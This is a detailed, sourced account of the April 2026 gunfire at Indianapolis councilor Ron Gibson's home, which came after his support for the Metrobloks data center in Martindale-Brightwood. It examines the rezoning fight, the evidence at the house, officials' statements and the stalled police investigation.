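# The police investigation of the April 2026 shooting at Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson's home

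## Ron Gibson and the data center dispute before the shooting

Ron Gibson is a Democratic member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, the 25-member elected legislature of Indianapolis and Marion County. Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired about 13 rounds at his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers", as Angelo reported in *A councilmember backed a data center project* (2026). The Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department (IMPD) leads the investigation. The note did not name a particular project, but Gibson had spent half a year defending a $500 million data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood in his district. A city commission approved the project on 1 April. The growth of artificial intelligence has sharply increased demand for data centers, which house computers that store and process information.

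### Gibson and the council

Gibson sat on the council from 2000 to 2007 and returned after the 2023 election. He won the Democratic primary in District 8, on the city's northeast side, by 1,726 votes to 1,361 and ran unopposed in November, according to Ballotpedia's *Ron Gibson*. His term runs until 1 January 2028. He was 57 during the 2023 campaign and worked as a program manager at the health insurer Elevance Health, the public radio station WFYI reported in *Meet the candidate for City-County Council District 8* (2023). In the station's questionnaire, Gibson said he would deal with environmental problems in his district by first seeking the community's input.

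The council helps decide rezoning requests, which seek to change what a city ordinance allows an owner to build on a piece of land. Each request goes first to a hearing examiner, a contractor who holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, according to a report on the Metrobloks case by Mirror Indy (2026), a nonprofit newsroom. It then goes to the Metropolitan Development Commission. The mayor appoints five of the commission's nine members and the council appoints four, according to the roster in the commission's *Hearing (March 4, 2026) Meeting Notice* (2026). The council acts last and usually approves the commission's decisions in a batch.

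### What Metrobloks proposed

Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, wanted to build a two-building data center on the site of the former Sherman Drive-In, near 25th Street and Sherman Drive. Planners at the city's Department of Metropolitan Development (2026) put the site at 13.68 acres. The larger building would cover about 112,640 square feet and have 25 electrical generators. The smaller, facing Sherman Drive and the houses across it, would cover about 55,500 square feet and have 11 generators. News reports and Gibson described the lot as vacant since the drive-in closed in the 1980s, though the planners recorded truck and trailer parking there.

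The land was zoned for light industry. Metrobloks asked the city to rezone it as a more flexible commercial district that could include a data center, and to waive some building rules, mainly the 38-foot height limit, which would rise to 70 feet. The planners recommended approval, with conditions. A noise study had found that, without barriers, the generators and cooling units would exceed the recommended 55 decibels at the edge of a residential lot. The city's ordinance has no numerical noise limit, so the study used a figure from federal guidelines and other Indiana towns. The planners asked for sound barriers around the equipment and a ban on testing it before 7 a.m. or after 6 p.m.

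Metrobloks's main selling point was that the project was small. Google had recently withdrawn a proposal to build on more than 460 acres in Franklin Township, in the southeastern part of the county, after months of protest. Metrobloks planned to rent space to several tenants, and its attorney, Tyler Ochs, mentioned hospitals, banks and schools. As of September 2025, it had not signed any tenants.

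Mirror Indy (2026) also reported an estimate that the project would generate $10 million a year in property tax, and a pledge from Metrobloks of $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. The company's chief executive, Ernest Popescu, said on 1 April that the infrastructure money could rise to $20 million, depending on the size of the tax abatement the company was still negotiating with the city. Gibson put the offer more strongly in his statement after the vote, which Rauworth quoted in *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval* (2026). He presented the $2.5 million as settled and cited estimates of at least $20 million more to follow. He also said the project could create jobs and bring in long-term tax revenue for infrastructure, housing and essential services.

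### Why residents objected

Railroads and lead smelters shaped Martindale-Brightwood for decades, then closed and left contamination that residents have spent years trying to clean up, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026). The drive-in site is itself a brownfield, meaning land that earlier use may have polluted. The neighborhood's median household income at the last census was about $24,000, half that of Marion County, according to Mirror Indy's 2025 report on the first public meeting about the project.

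Contamination was therefore the first worry, and the company's answer was limited. Ochs told the February hearing that a "phase one" assessment in September 2025 had found no recognized environmental conditions and called for no further action, WRTV reported in *Hearing examiner recommends approval for Metrobloks data center despite community pushback* (2026). Such an assessment normally consists of a records search and a site visit, without soil samples. Metrobloks promised to keep testing the soil during construction. Cierra Johnson, president of the neighborhood group One Voice Martindale Brightwood, replied that the land had stood empty for so long because of its pollutants and that the plan did not show the care the land needed.

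Residents also feared noise, higher electricity bills and heavy water use. At the first public meeting, when residents asked where the water would come from, Popescu said he hadn't thought of that and would probably connect to the city supply. Metrobloks later planned a closed-loop cooling system, which workers fill once and which then recirculates the same water. It would take about 19,000 gallons for the first building and 47,500 for the second. For electricity, the company planned its own contracts with the utility, AES Indiana, and promised to pay for any upgrades.

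The objection Metrobloks could do least about was that residents wanted the land used for other things. They had drawn up a quality-of-life plan for 2025 to 2030, which the city had certified. They wanted shops, pharmacies, health centers and jobs for people who live nearby, and Popescu had told them that data centers create few permanent jobs, most of them highly skilled. The planners' report on the rezoning did not mention the quality-of-life plan. Indianapolis also had no zoning category for data centers. Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, argued that if the city allowed one beside a grocery store, a library and houses, it could allow one anywhere.

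In the fall of 2025, community leaders formed a coalition, Protect Martindale-Brightwood, to fight the project, and local clergy later joined the opposition. It is unclear how many residents supported the data center. Gibson said in February 2026 that some did. Two days later, Denell Howard, pastor of a neighborhood church, told WFYI that he had not yet met a resident who supported it (*Martindale-Brightwood data center advances despite months of resident pushback*, 2026).

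### Gibson's position, September 2025 to February 2026

Gibson was more favorable to data centers than his colleagues from the start, and had been the only councilor to publicly support Google's plan. A Metrobloks representative called him some months before the company met with the neighborhood on 23 September 2025. About 50 people attended the meeting, and most of those who spoke opposed the project. Gibson told reporters afterward that he had given it his initial support, but that this was "contingent upon neighborhood leaders buying in" (Mirror Indy, October 2025). He said he would "sign off" if those leaders told him the project was bad for the area, apparently meaning he would drop it.

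According to reports from the September meeting, Gibson stated his support and the condition on the same evening. Some later articles present the condition as something he added afterward, or date it to October.

On 11 October, Gibson emailed residents a document listing Metrobloks's commitments, and one resident replied that he was not listening to his constituents. Two days later, nearly 100 people gathered at 25th and Sherman and stopped traffic. The company filed its rezoning request on 16 October, according to WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood residents warn proposed data center could repeat history* (2026). A second public meeting, planned for 21 October, did not take place. Paula Brooks, an adviser to the coalition, said Metrobloks had pulled out and asked to meet community leaders privately instead.

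Before the first scheduled hearing, on 11 December, Gibson gave the TV station WRTV a statement supporting the project. He said it would bring investment and new life to a long-empty site, and that he wanted any development to fit the neighborhood. He no longer made his support conditional on neighborhood leaders' agreement. A registered neighborhood organization used its right to an automatic postponement, which moved the hearing to January. The examiner did not take up the case until February.

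By January, Gibson and the data center's opponents were openly in conflict. At a community forum on January 8, Gibson said that some data centers were bad for the community, that others might be a good investment, and that the council had to work out which were which (Mirror Indy, 2026). One constituent complained that he had already made up his mind about the one in her neighborhood. The following week, local clergy said he had "blatantly disrespected" pastors who opposed it. Gibson told Mirror Indy (2026) that this was false, and that he had told some of the pastors they would have to "agree to disagree". He had also written to the hearing examiner to express his "strong support".

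On 10 February opponents asked Mayor Joe Hogsett to step in, and his office replied that it did not get involved in zoning decisions. Gibson issued a statement the same day, which WRTV carried in *Residents continue to push back against proposed data center development in Martindale-Brightwood*. He said he had attended neighborhood meetings for months and still supported the project. He also said that, based on the information he had, the company had "ruled out environmental impacts", a broader claim than a phase one assessment of the soil could support.

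Gibson spoke for the project at the examiner's hearing on 12 February. He argued that the site had contributed nothing to the neighborhood for more than 40 years. He called the residents' questions valid and said he would not back the request if he thought it placed unreasonable new burdens on nearby homes or businesses. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that six other Democratic councilors had issued a joint statement half an hour before the hearing, siding with the neighborhood and asking Metrobloks to pause or withdraw until the city had rules for data centers. A seventh Democrat, Jesse Brown, whose district includes part of Martindale-Brightwood, asked the examiner in person to refuse the request. The examiner, Judy Weerts Hall, recommended approval, and the opponents appealed to the full commission.

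Shonna Majors, director of the Brightwood Community Center, said afterward that Gibson had disappointed her because he had told reporters in the fall that his support depended on the community's. Her complaint seems fair on the published record. The neighborhood's organized leadership opposed the project, and Gibson supported it anyway. He argued that it was good for the district but did not claim that the leaders had changed their minds.

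### The 1 April vote and the call-down

The commission heard the appeal on 1 April 2026. Dozens of opponents gathered outside the City-County Building before the hearing, which lasted about two hours. Gibson spoke in favor of the project. The commission then approved it 6 to 2, and its members did not explain their votes. Audience members shouted at Gibson after the result, and a Mirror Indy photographer took a picture of him smiling as they shouted. State Representative Gregory Porter, who had spoken for the residents, called the decision "a slap in the face" to the community.

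On 1 April, Gibson argued for the rezoning at the hearing and endorsed the result in a statement. Contrary to a common version of the story, he did not vote for the data center that day, because he is not a member of the commission. His name is not on its March roster, and Angelo made the same point the day after the shooting.

As the district's councilor, Gibson could "call down" the rezoning, which means asking the full council to hear it and vote on it separately. Under Indiana's planning law, as reproduced by FindLaw, the council may decide by a majority of those voting to schedule a hearing at its next regular meeting after the commission certifies its recommendation. The member whose district contains the land may ask the council president for a hearing. If the council doesn't schedule one, the rezoning takes effect as though the council had adopted it at that meeting. If the council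 holds a hearing and votes the rezoning down, it fails. If the council schedules a hearing but doesn't act before the legal deadline, the rezoning takes effect.

Inaction therefore favors the developer. The statute leaves the scheduling vote to the whole council, but in practice only the councilor for the affected district could readily intervene. WFYI added a clarification to its February report that only that councilor may call a rezoning down. Councilor Michael-Paul Hart had done so with Google's project in Franklin Township in 2025. After the 1 April vote, Gibson told Mirror Indy and the *Indianapolis Recorder* that he would not call this project down. He said the commission's job was to judge projects against land-use standards, and this one had met them. He promised to work instead on making the company's commitments "meaningful, enforceable" and of direct benefit to residents.

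For that reason, Indiana Public Media's *Controversial data center is approved for Indianapolis neighborhood* (2026) described the project as likely guaranteed to go forward and a call-down as unlikely. The council approved the rezoning on 4 May. A call-down might not have changed the outcome. At least seven of the 25 councilors had publicly sided with the neighborhood by February, well short of a majority, and nobody knows how the rest would have voted after a public hearing. But a call-down would have given opponents that hearing and made each councilor take a position on this project.

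Johnson said after the vote that opponents still hoped Metrobloks would "pack up their things and go home" but were open to reworking the project to suit the neighborhood. Protect Martindale-Brightwood was considering legal action against the approval, according to WIBC's *Metrobloks’ $500M Data Center Approved for Indy Neighborhood*.

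## The gunfire, the note and the first police response on 6 April 2026

IMPD confirmed on 6 April that someone had fired at Gibson's house. Information about the time of the shooting, the number of rounds and the note came from Gibson, in a written statement that afternoon and remarks to reporters that evening. His two accounts differ in places, which explains much of the disagreement between news reports.

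### Monday by the clock

In his written statement, which WRTV's *‘No Data Centers’* carried in full, Gibson estimated that the shots came sometime between about 12:45 and 12:50 a.m., less than an hour after Easter Sunday ended. He and his 8-year-old son were at home, and neither was hurt.

Gibson said that evening that he had first mistaken the noise for breaking glass. He did not realize until morning that bullets had hit the house, according to Indy Politics, a local political news site. IMPD officers went to the house just after 9 a.m. on a report of shots fired. WRTV, citing police, said Gibson had reported the attack himself, while most other outlets did not say who called. A separate Indy Politics story said IMPD "responded immediately", which must mean immediately after the call.

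Investigators examined the front of the house that day. Gibson released his statement in the afternoon, and the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) had quoted it by 3:13 p.m. The City-County Council held its monthly meeting at 6 p.m. with extra security. The data center was not on the agenda. Gibson attended and spoke to reporters with other councilors around him.

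### The damage to the house

The damage is the best-supported part of the story because it does not depend on Gibson's word. Officers found several bullet holes in the front door and a shattered glass storm door, according to WIBC's *Councilor Ron Gibson’s Indy Home Targeted in Shooting*. *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (Dorgan, 2026) includes press photographs of investigators outside the house and examining the holes in the door. At least one is by Kelly Wilkinson of the *Indianapolis Star*.

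Most of the close-up pictures came from Gibson. One, in Weddle's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026), shows a wooden door with small holes scattered across it. Others, in CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*, show the holes, the broken glass and the note. Sara Hindi, the council's chief communications officer, provided the picture of the damaged door in the Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says someone fired shots at his home* (2026). The caption does not say who took it, so it may have originally come from Gibson too.

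It is less clear how far the bullets traveled. Gibson wrote that the dining room table, where his son had played with Legos the day before, was "just steps from where those bullets struck", but this does not establish that a bullet reached the room. The April reports described damage only at the entrance. In late May, WRTV reported that the doors and walls of the house had since been repaired. Those walls could have been interior walls behind the door or exterior walls around it. IMPD's first statement did not give the number of rounds, if any, that passed through the door.

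### How many rounds

Gibson's written statement put the number of shots at 13, and most headlines repeated that figure. That evening he said 13 to 15, according to Indy Politics, while WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* reported "at least 15". Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* also covered his evening remarks but reported 13. IMPD gave no count in its first statement, so all of these figures come from Gibson.

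None of these outlets explained how he arrived at the number. If he counted holes, it was an estimate, because a bullet that missed the house would leave no hole and one that passed through a door into a wall would leave more than one. Angelo wrote of 13 bullet holes, not 13 rounds. Spent casings or an audio recording of the shots would give a more reliable total. Until police publish one, "about 13" is a fair description.

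Police did not describe a weapon in their first statement. Most revolvers hold five to eight rounds, so the thirteen shots Gibson reported suggest a semi-automatic gun, a pause to reload or a second gun. This is an inference from his number, not a police finding.

### The note

Gibson's photograph shows a handwritten note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" in a ziplock bag under a doormat. Gibson's statement said the note was on his doorstep, and CBS News reported that it was in a zip-closed bag there. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home* reported that it was under the doormat, as did Dorgan, citing the local station FOX59. Both descriptions fit the photograph, since the mat was on the doorstep.

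IMPD's first statement, as news outlets quoted or summarized it, did not mention the note, so the evidence for it on that first day was Gibson's word and his photograph. There is no particular reason to doubt either. An evidence technician went to the house to take photographs and collect evidence, but police did not list what the technician took away.

One person, or people acting together, probably fired the shots and left the note, though this is also an inference, if a strong one. It would be a remarkable coincidence if someone unconnected to the shooting had left an anonymous message about data centers at the same door on the same night, five days after the commission's vote. Gibson wrote that "an individual" did both, but nobody has publicly described seeing that person. The reports also do not give the exact time he found the note, so someone else could have left it before or after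 the shooting.

Whoever left the note had to come up to the door, so at least that part of the attack did not happen from a passing car. The sealed bag suggests some preparation and may have been meant to keep the paper dry. The bag and note might also have helped investigators, because plastic and paper can both hold fingerprints or DNA, and a handwritten message can be compared with other writing. IMPD did not say on 6 April whether it had found any such traces.

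The three-word message did not name Gibson or a project, and it set no deadline. The coalition Protect Martindale-Brightwood said that day that it had no connection to any sign or message at the scene.

### What Gibson and his son heard

Gibson wrote in a statement that he and his son "were awakened by the sound of gunfire" and that he immediately ran to reassure the boy. Mirror Indy (2026) and The Indiana Lawyer therefore reported that he woke to gunshots. On its own, the statement suggests that he knew at the time that someone was shooting at the house.

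His evening account was different. Axios reported that he and his son woke to the sound of breaking glass and that he did not learn until morning that gunfire had broken the storm door. WIBC also reported that breaking glass woke them, just before 1 a.m.

The two accounts can both be true. By the afternoon Gibson knew the noise had been gunfire and described it that way, while in the evening he described what he had thought it was when he woke. The glass in the storm door did break, so he may well have heard breaking glass, as he said. A parent might also run to a child's room after hearing glass break at night, without suspecting a gun.

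Angelo wrote that Gibson woke just before 1 a.m. to find 13 bullet holes and the note, which is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. Gibson did not say in his statement, which Angelo cited, that he found the damage at that hour. In his evening remarks, he said, "When I woke up in the morning and saw the gunshots, I was shocked," according to Indy Politics. Angelo probably combined two events that the statement described side by side.

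A smaller difference concerns whether the boy woke up. According to the written statement, he woke with his father. Indy Politics reported that he was asleep when the shots came and that, as of Monday evening, he still did not know what had happened. These accounts could both be true if the noise woke him and he went back to bed without learning the cause. Gibson said that he had "shielded" his son from the event, and WIBC reported that this included keeping him away from certain rooms.

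### IMPD's first statement

The department said on Monday that officers had found evidence of gunshots at the house, that nobody was injured, and that police believed it was an "isolated, targeted incident". Sergeant Amanda Hibschman, whom Weddle identified as the spokesperson, said the FBI was assisting. Police had not identified a suspect.

IMPD did not define "isolated" or "targeted", or explain how it had reached that view. In ordinary police usage, "targeted" means that the shooter chose the person or the address. "Isolated" usually means that police know of no related attacks and see no immediate danger to the wider public. With no suspect, police could not have known whether the shooter would do it again, so "isolated" is best read as describing only what they had found by Monday. The council had asked for more security at that night's meeting.

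The phrase also leaves out the motive. A shooter can target a house over a personal quarrel as easily as over a political one, and IMPD did not tell the public on Monday that the data center was the reason. That connection came from the note at Gibson's door, and news outlets reported it with varying caution. CBS News wrote that the shooting appeared to be politically motivated. Sarnoff (2026), in *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home*, wrote that it appeared to be linked to the recent vote. Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026) said that the details were not yet clear. The political explanation was the most plausible from the start, since the bullet holes and the note were at the same door, but police had not yet confirmed it.

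### The eight hours before the police call

Roughly eight and a quarter hours passed between the time Gibson gave for the shots and the call to police. According to his evening account, the call was delayed because he did not know that anyone had fired at the house. Nightingale's *Indianapolis city councilor’s home shot up days after backing controversial data center* also links the late call to the late discovery, citing an interview Gibson gave to FOX59.

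Neither IMPD nor Gibson said that the delay had damaged any evidence, so its effects can only be inferred. The clearest loss was the chance of catching someone nearby. Officers who arrived within minutes might have stopped a car or a person on foot, but by 9 a.m. the shooter had had time to leave the city, hide a gun and wash their clothes. Passing cars, animals or people could also have moved spent casings or blurred footprints in the hours before anyone knew to protect the area.

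Other evidence would have lasted, including bullets lodged in wood or plaster and the bullet holes, which can still show the angle of fire. The mat and the bag would have partly protected the note from the weather, though anyone who handled the bag before police arrived could have added or smudged fingerprints. Many security cameras keep recordings for days or weeks, so footage would not necessarily have been lost after eight hours. Officers also had daylight for their search.

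### Evidence missing from the first reports

The reports from 6 and 7 April do not mention shell casings. A semi-automatic gun normally ejects an empty casing with each shot, and the marks on casings can help investigators link a weapon to other shootings. Police may have found casings without disclosing it, as they often do early in an investigation. Or the shooter may have picked them up or used a revolver, which holds its casings until someone empties it.

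Those reports also did not describe any video of the shooting from a doorbell camera at Gibson's home, a neighbor's camera or a public camera. IMPD had said in 2024 that it was investing in public safety cameras, mobile camera trailers and automated license plate readers. Nobody reported whether any of these covered the streets around the house.

The early coverage also included no accounts from neighbors who heard the gunfire. More than a dozen shots in a residential area would probably have woken other people, some of whom might have noticed a car, a voice or the exact time. In its statement, IMPD mentioned only the morning call and did not say whether anyone had called 911 during the night. A neighbor's account or the time stamp on a 911 call could help check Gibson's estimate of when the shooting happened.

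Police were probably not alerted to the gunfire automatically. Some cities use gunshot detection systems, networks of microphones that pick up sounds resembling gunfire, estimate where they came from and notify police without waiting for a call. Indianapolis tested systems from three companies on its near east side for nine weeks but decided against buying one, according to the Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department's *IMPD Provides Public Safety Technology Update* (2024). The systems led officers to about as much evidence as 911 calls did. Some brought officers to the scene faster, but the comparison did not account for where the officers were when the alert came in. The department judged that the benefit did not justify the cost and put the $1,012,445 set aside for the technology toward Tasers.

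If that decision still held in April 2026, police had no such system to alert them to the shots at Gibson's door and would have depended on a call or on an officer close enough to hear. A working system might have brought them to the house while Gibson still thought he had heard breaking glass, but the pilot gives little reason to assume that they would have collected more evidence there.

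## What Gibson, city officials and council colleagues said

Gibson, the city's leaders and the data center's developer all condemned the shooting on the day it happened. They differed in how directly they linked it to the data center and in what they wanted people to do next. Gibson did not change his position on the project.

### The first written statements

Council President Maggie Lewis seems to have commented first. Indy Politics reported that she released her statement on Monday, before Gibson released his that afternoon. She wrote on behalf of the whole City-County Council, which she described as "deeply disturbed and heartbroken". Mirror Indy quoted the first part as "deeply concerned", but the full text that WRTV and WIBC published uses "disturbed".

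Lewis referred to a "reported discharge of gunfire" and a "threatening message", without repeating what the message said. The words "No Data Centers" could appear on a protester's sign, but here they were a threat because someone left them at a door full of bullet holes.

Lewis also called the attack an "alarming and unacceptable escalation", which suggests it grew out of something already under way, but she did not say whom she held responsible for the escalation. Before 6 April, reporters had described opposition in the form of testimony, petitions to officials, a street protest and some heckling. Axios wrote that resistance to data centers was widespread in Marion County but had not turned violent before.

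Lewis asked anyone with information to cooperate fully with the police. She also restated the council's commitment to letting public servants work "free from fear, harassment, or harm", but proposed no specific measure. By late May councilors were considering one, described in WFYI's *Proposal would remove councilors’ home addresses from ethics forms after shooting* (2026). At the council meeting on Monday evening, Lewis spoke to Gibson directly and much less formally. According to Weddle, Lewis apologized for what had happened, said his colleagues were praying for him and told him to let them know what he needed.

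Gibson's written statement was mostly about his home and his son. He also accepted that public service brings "strong opinions and disagreement" but said that violence was never the answer, especially when it put families at risk. He wrote that he was a father and a neighbor as well as a public servant, and that the shooting had brought into the neighborhood the violence he worked against every day. Gibson, whom some constituents had accused since October of not listening to them, said the shooting would not deter him and promised to serve the district with "respect for all voices".

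Gibson's statement did not defend the data center or mention Metrobloks, and it referred to the dispute only by quoting the note. He ended by praying "that justice is served" and thanking IMPD, the FBI and "Homeland Security" for their work. He did not specify whether he meant the federal department or Indiana's state agency of the same name. Indy Politics reported that the Department of Homeland Security had been at the house. When police told reporters about outside help, they mentioned only the FBI.

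### Gibson's remarks that evening

Speaking to reporters at the council meeting, Gibson thanked Jesus that he was still alive and said he had been "scared" and "frightened" when he saw the damage. He had kept the shooting from his son.

He also talked about whoever fired the shots. "My faith calls me to forgive," he said, according to Indy Politics. "I would just ask why." A few hours earlier he had written that he wanted those responsible held accountable, and he didn't take that back.

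His question is a little surprising, because the note had given a reason of sorts. Gibson did not doubt that someone had meant to attack him, which he called "obvious", WIBC reported. He was probably asking how anyone could go from opposing a building to shooting at a house where a child was asleep, though he did not elaborate.

Gibson said that people who disagreed with him were free to argue and to express their ideas, but that it was "never okay to threaten somebody with violence". He said he would keep coming to work every day.

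### His position on the data center

Gibson told reporters that he still believed he had "made the right decision" in backing the data center, Axios reported. He said it would help move the area "from blight to opportunity".

Gibson had made the same argument before the shooting. At the commission's hearing on 1 April, he said construction would support roughly 300 jobs over three years. CBS News reported that the crowd booed when he came up to speak, and that most people stood shortly afterward when someone asked those who disapproved of the project to rise. In a statement after the vote, which the Associated Press quoted, he described the site as "underutilized for years" and the approval as a step toward making it productive again.

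Gibson could still have called the rezoning down without abandoning the project, but nothing in his reported remarks on 6 April suggested he was reconsidering his refusal.

Gibson had supported the project without conditions since December and had ruled out a call-down five days before the shooting. There is no sign that the attack determined his position, but it probably made it harder for him to reconsider. If he had withdrawn his support that week, or even agreed to a hearing, it would have looked as though the gunfire had worked, and someone else might have tried the same thing. That was bad luck for the peaceful opponents, who had wanted a hearing all along.

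### Mayor Hogsett

Mayor Joe Hogsett wrote on X that he was thankful Gibson and his son were safe after a "scary ordeal", the Indianapolis Recorder reported. He said violence was never the answer "no matter our differences", and that every family should be able to feel safe at home.

Hogsett also promised to use all available resources to find those responsible. He heads the city government, which includes IMPD, whereas the councilors could only urge the police to act. The published reports do not specify what resources he meant, such as extra detectives or a reward.

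He did not mention the data center. His office had told the project's opponents in February that it stayed out of zoning decisions, and his response to the shooting was consistent with that.

### Council colleagues

In an emailed statement quoted by The Indiana Lawyer, the council's Republican caucus said it was "outraged and disturbed", hoped IMPD would swiftly bring the perpetrator to justice, and was praying for Gibson and his son. Gibson is a Democrat, but the fight over Metrobloks had never simply followed party lines. The seven councilors who publicly sided with the neighborhood in February were also Democrats.

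Brian Mowery, the Republican minority leader, told Indy Politics it was "disgusting" that someone would shoot up a house over a public disagreement. "This isn't the Wild West," he said. He saw the attack as part of a troubling trend of political tensions becoming personal and dangerous, and told frustrated residents that the best way to act on their anger was to vote.

That advice was of limited use for this project. The council was due to take up the data center's rezoning within weeks, but Gibson's term runs until the start of 2028, so residents could not vote him out over it until 2027. They could still lobby the other councilors or go to court, and Protect Martindale-Brightwood was already considering a lawsuit.

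Some opponents used the kind of pressure that Mowery had recommended, threatening to vote councilors out. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) described how Black Church Coalition organizers warned in April that councilors who seemed to be going against their constituents on data centers, including Gibson, could expect a fight at election time.

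It is less clear how Gibson's Democratic critics on the council responded individually. Axios reported that many councilors condemned the violence, but it quoted only Gibson and Lewis doing so. Several councilors stood around Gibson while he talked to reporters. Jesse Brown, who had asked the hearing examiner in person to refuse the rezoning, is not mentioned in that article or in the reports by Weddle and Mirror Indy. Lewis's statement formally covered him because she wrote for the entire council. WFYI (2026) reported that in May Brown tried to force a public hearing on the rezoning before the council's final vote.

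### Metrobloks

The developer, Metrobloks, also responded on Monday, saying it was "shocked and deeply saddened" by the shooting and relieved that nobody was physically hurt, according to *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home after vote* (Sarnoff, 2026). It added that "violence, threats, and intimidation" had no place in civic discourse and that debate had to stay within the bounds of respect, safety and the rule of law.

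Lewis had used the same three nouns in the same order. Metrobloks may have borrowed them from her statement, or both may have used a stock phrase. Either way, any city official could have written the company's statement. In the passages that Sarnoff quoted, the company did not name Gibson or its own data center, and mentioned only the strong opinions that "public projects" can generate. That is an odd term for a private development, although the project did need public approval.

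Metrobloks had good reason to be cautious because the council's vote was a month away, and using the attack on its main supporter to argue for the project would have risked offending councilors whose support it still needed. The coalition opposing the project also condemned the violence.

### Statements about the motive

IMPD had called the shooting targeted but had not said why anyone would target Gibson. Mowery went furthest in suggesting a motive. He told Indy Politics that disliking what an official had done did not entitle anyone to shoot up the official's house, which treats Gibson's support for the project as the shooter's reason. Gibson mentioned the note near the start of his account of the attack and followed it with remarks about political disagreement, but he did not say outright that his support for the project was the motive.

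Lewis was slightly more cautious. She wrote that no official should have to fear for their safety because of their "public service or policy positions", so she clearly thought politics was behind the attack, but she did not say which policy. Metrobloks made a similar link by referring to public projects. Hogsett's statement was general enough to apply to almost any attack on a politician's home.

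The note made a political motive likely, and Gibson's colleagues agreed. But none of them cited evidence beyond what Gibson and the police had already made public, so their agreement is not separate confirmation.

It was less safe to assume that the shooter was one of Gibson's constituents. Mowery's advice about voting makes most sense if the attacker was a frustrated resident, which nobody had established. Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, told the Associated Press that data centers had become a target for extremists with a range of anti-technology, anti-government and environmental views. She said local arguments had made them a symbol for grievances across the political spectrum. She was describing a general pattern and offered no evidence about who shot at Gibson's house. Still, someone with no stake in Martindale-Brightwood could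 have read about the 1 April vote and written the same note.

Police told the Washington Examiner that they believed the shooting was "an isolated incident". That is compatible with Mowery's talk of a trend, since police were describing this one attack and he was talking about politics in general. In that day's reports, neither Mowery nor any other official accused a particular resident or group of carrying out the shooting.

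## The search for the shooter from April to December 2026

By 5 December 2026, eight months after the shooting, searches of news coverage had found no report of an arrest, a named suspect, a criminal charge or a reward. A charge or an arrest could still have gone unnoticed, because Indiana judges can seal a charging document until the defendant is in custody, and reporters might overlook an arrest on another gun charge if police did not mention Gibson.

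### The last dated statements

The firm statements about the case all come from its first days. The Washington Times (2026) reported on Tuesday 7 April that police had made no arrests. Moneywise's *Indianapolis city councillor says his home was shot at 13 times* said the same "as of Thursday morning". The Moneywise article is undated, but the first Thursday after the shooting was 9 April. Neither article quoted a police official about the lack of arrests.

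In late May, WFYI and WRTV both mentioned the shooting in stories about a proposal to remove councilors' home addresses from a public form. WRTV had also spoken to Gibson again. Neither story mentioned an arrest or a suspect, which a reporter describing the consequences of a shooting would normally do, so police had probably not announced an arrest by the end of May. For the six months after that, the only evidence is the absence of reports, which is weaker.

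WRTV wrote that police "investigated" the shooting in the spring, which doesn't mean they had closed the case. Police often withhold a suspect's name until prosecutors are ready to file a charge, so detectives may have a suspect they haven't announced.

### Who investigates

IMPD's North District Violent Crimes Task Force is handling the case, a police spokesperson told the *Indianapolis Business Journal*, whose report The Indiana Lawyer carried. The FBI is assisting, and an FBI spokesperson told ABC News that IMPD was in the lead, according to Sarnoff. Some later articles did not make IMPD's lead role clear. Moneywise wrote only that police and the FBI were investigating, and The Daily Wire's *Anti-Data Center Campaign Targeted Lawmaker Whose House Was Shot Up* did not include IMPD in its list of investigating agencies.

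When a city police department leads an investigation, its detectives normally take their evidence to the county prosecutor, who files charges under state law. The FBI can still help, for example with laboratory work, phone records or information about similar threats in other states. Neither the Indianapolis police nor the FBI has publicly described what the FBI did in this case.

The role of "Homeland Security", which Gibson thanked in his written statement, is less clear. According to WIBC, he told reporters that evening that it was "involved" along with IMPD and the FBI. The Daily Wire identified it as the Indiana Department of Homeland Security, which deals mainly with disasters, fires and building safety. But the Daily Wire gave no source and got Gibson's first name wrong, so he may have meant the federal department.

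Council President Maggie Lewis had urged people to take tips to the police. People in Indianapolis can also send them anonymously through Crime Stoppers of Central Indiana, which may pay up to $1,000 if the information leads to a felony arrest, according to a notice about another case from the radio station WYRZ. ATF, the federal agency that enforces gun and explosives laws, offered a larger reward of up to $5,000 for help identifying whoever killed a man in Indianapolis on 19 June 2026. There seems to be no comparable offer for the attack on Gibson's house, perhaps only because nobody was hurt.

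### What the note can show about motive

The note is the main evidence that the data center dispute motivated the shooting. If the shooter wrote it or knew about it, they probably wanted Gibson to connect the gunfire with his support for the project.

It is much weaker evidence of who that person was. The words could have come from a neighbor worried about noise, an activist from another state or someone hostile to technology in general.

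The note could also have been a false lead. A person with a private grudge against Gibson might have used the dispute as cover, since the vote had been in the news all week. Someone who wanted to discredit the project's opponents could also have written it. Nothing published supports either idea, and both require more planning than the simple explanation. Detectives would still need to ask Gibson about personal quarrels before ruling them out.

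It is also not certain when the note arrived. In a fuller account to the *Indianapolis Star*, which Moneywise summarized, Gibson said he woke to several loud bangs close to 1 a.m., did not turn on any lights and went back to bed. He said he noticed the bullet holes hours later, on his way home from the gym. If this is right, he had already gone out that morning without seeing the damage, perhaps by another door. Nobody has reported seeing the note before he got back, so someone could have left it at any time until then, though a second visitor remains unlikely.

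That version also differs from Gibson's two earlier accounts, one of gunfire and one of breaking glass. The differences don't cast serious doubt on whether the attack happened, since officers saw the damage. But if the case came to trial, a defense lawyer could use them to question the time of the shots, for which Gibson is the only public source.

According to WRTV, Gibson was calling the attack "political violence" by late May. He had said nothing that direct about the motive in April. He cited no new evidence for the term, and police may not have given him any.

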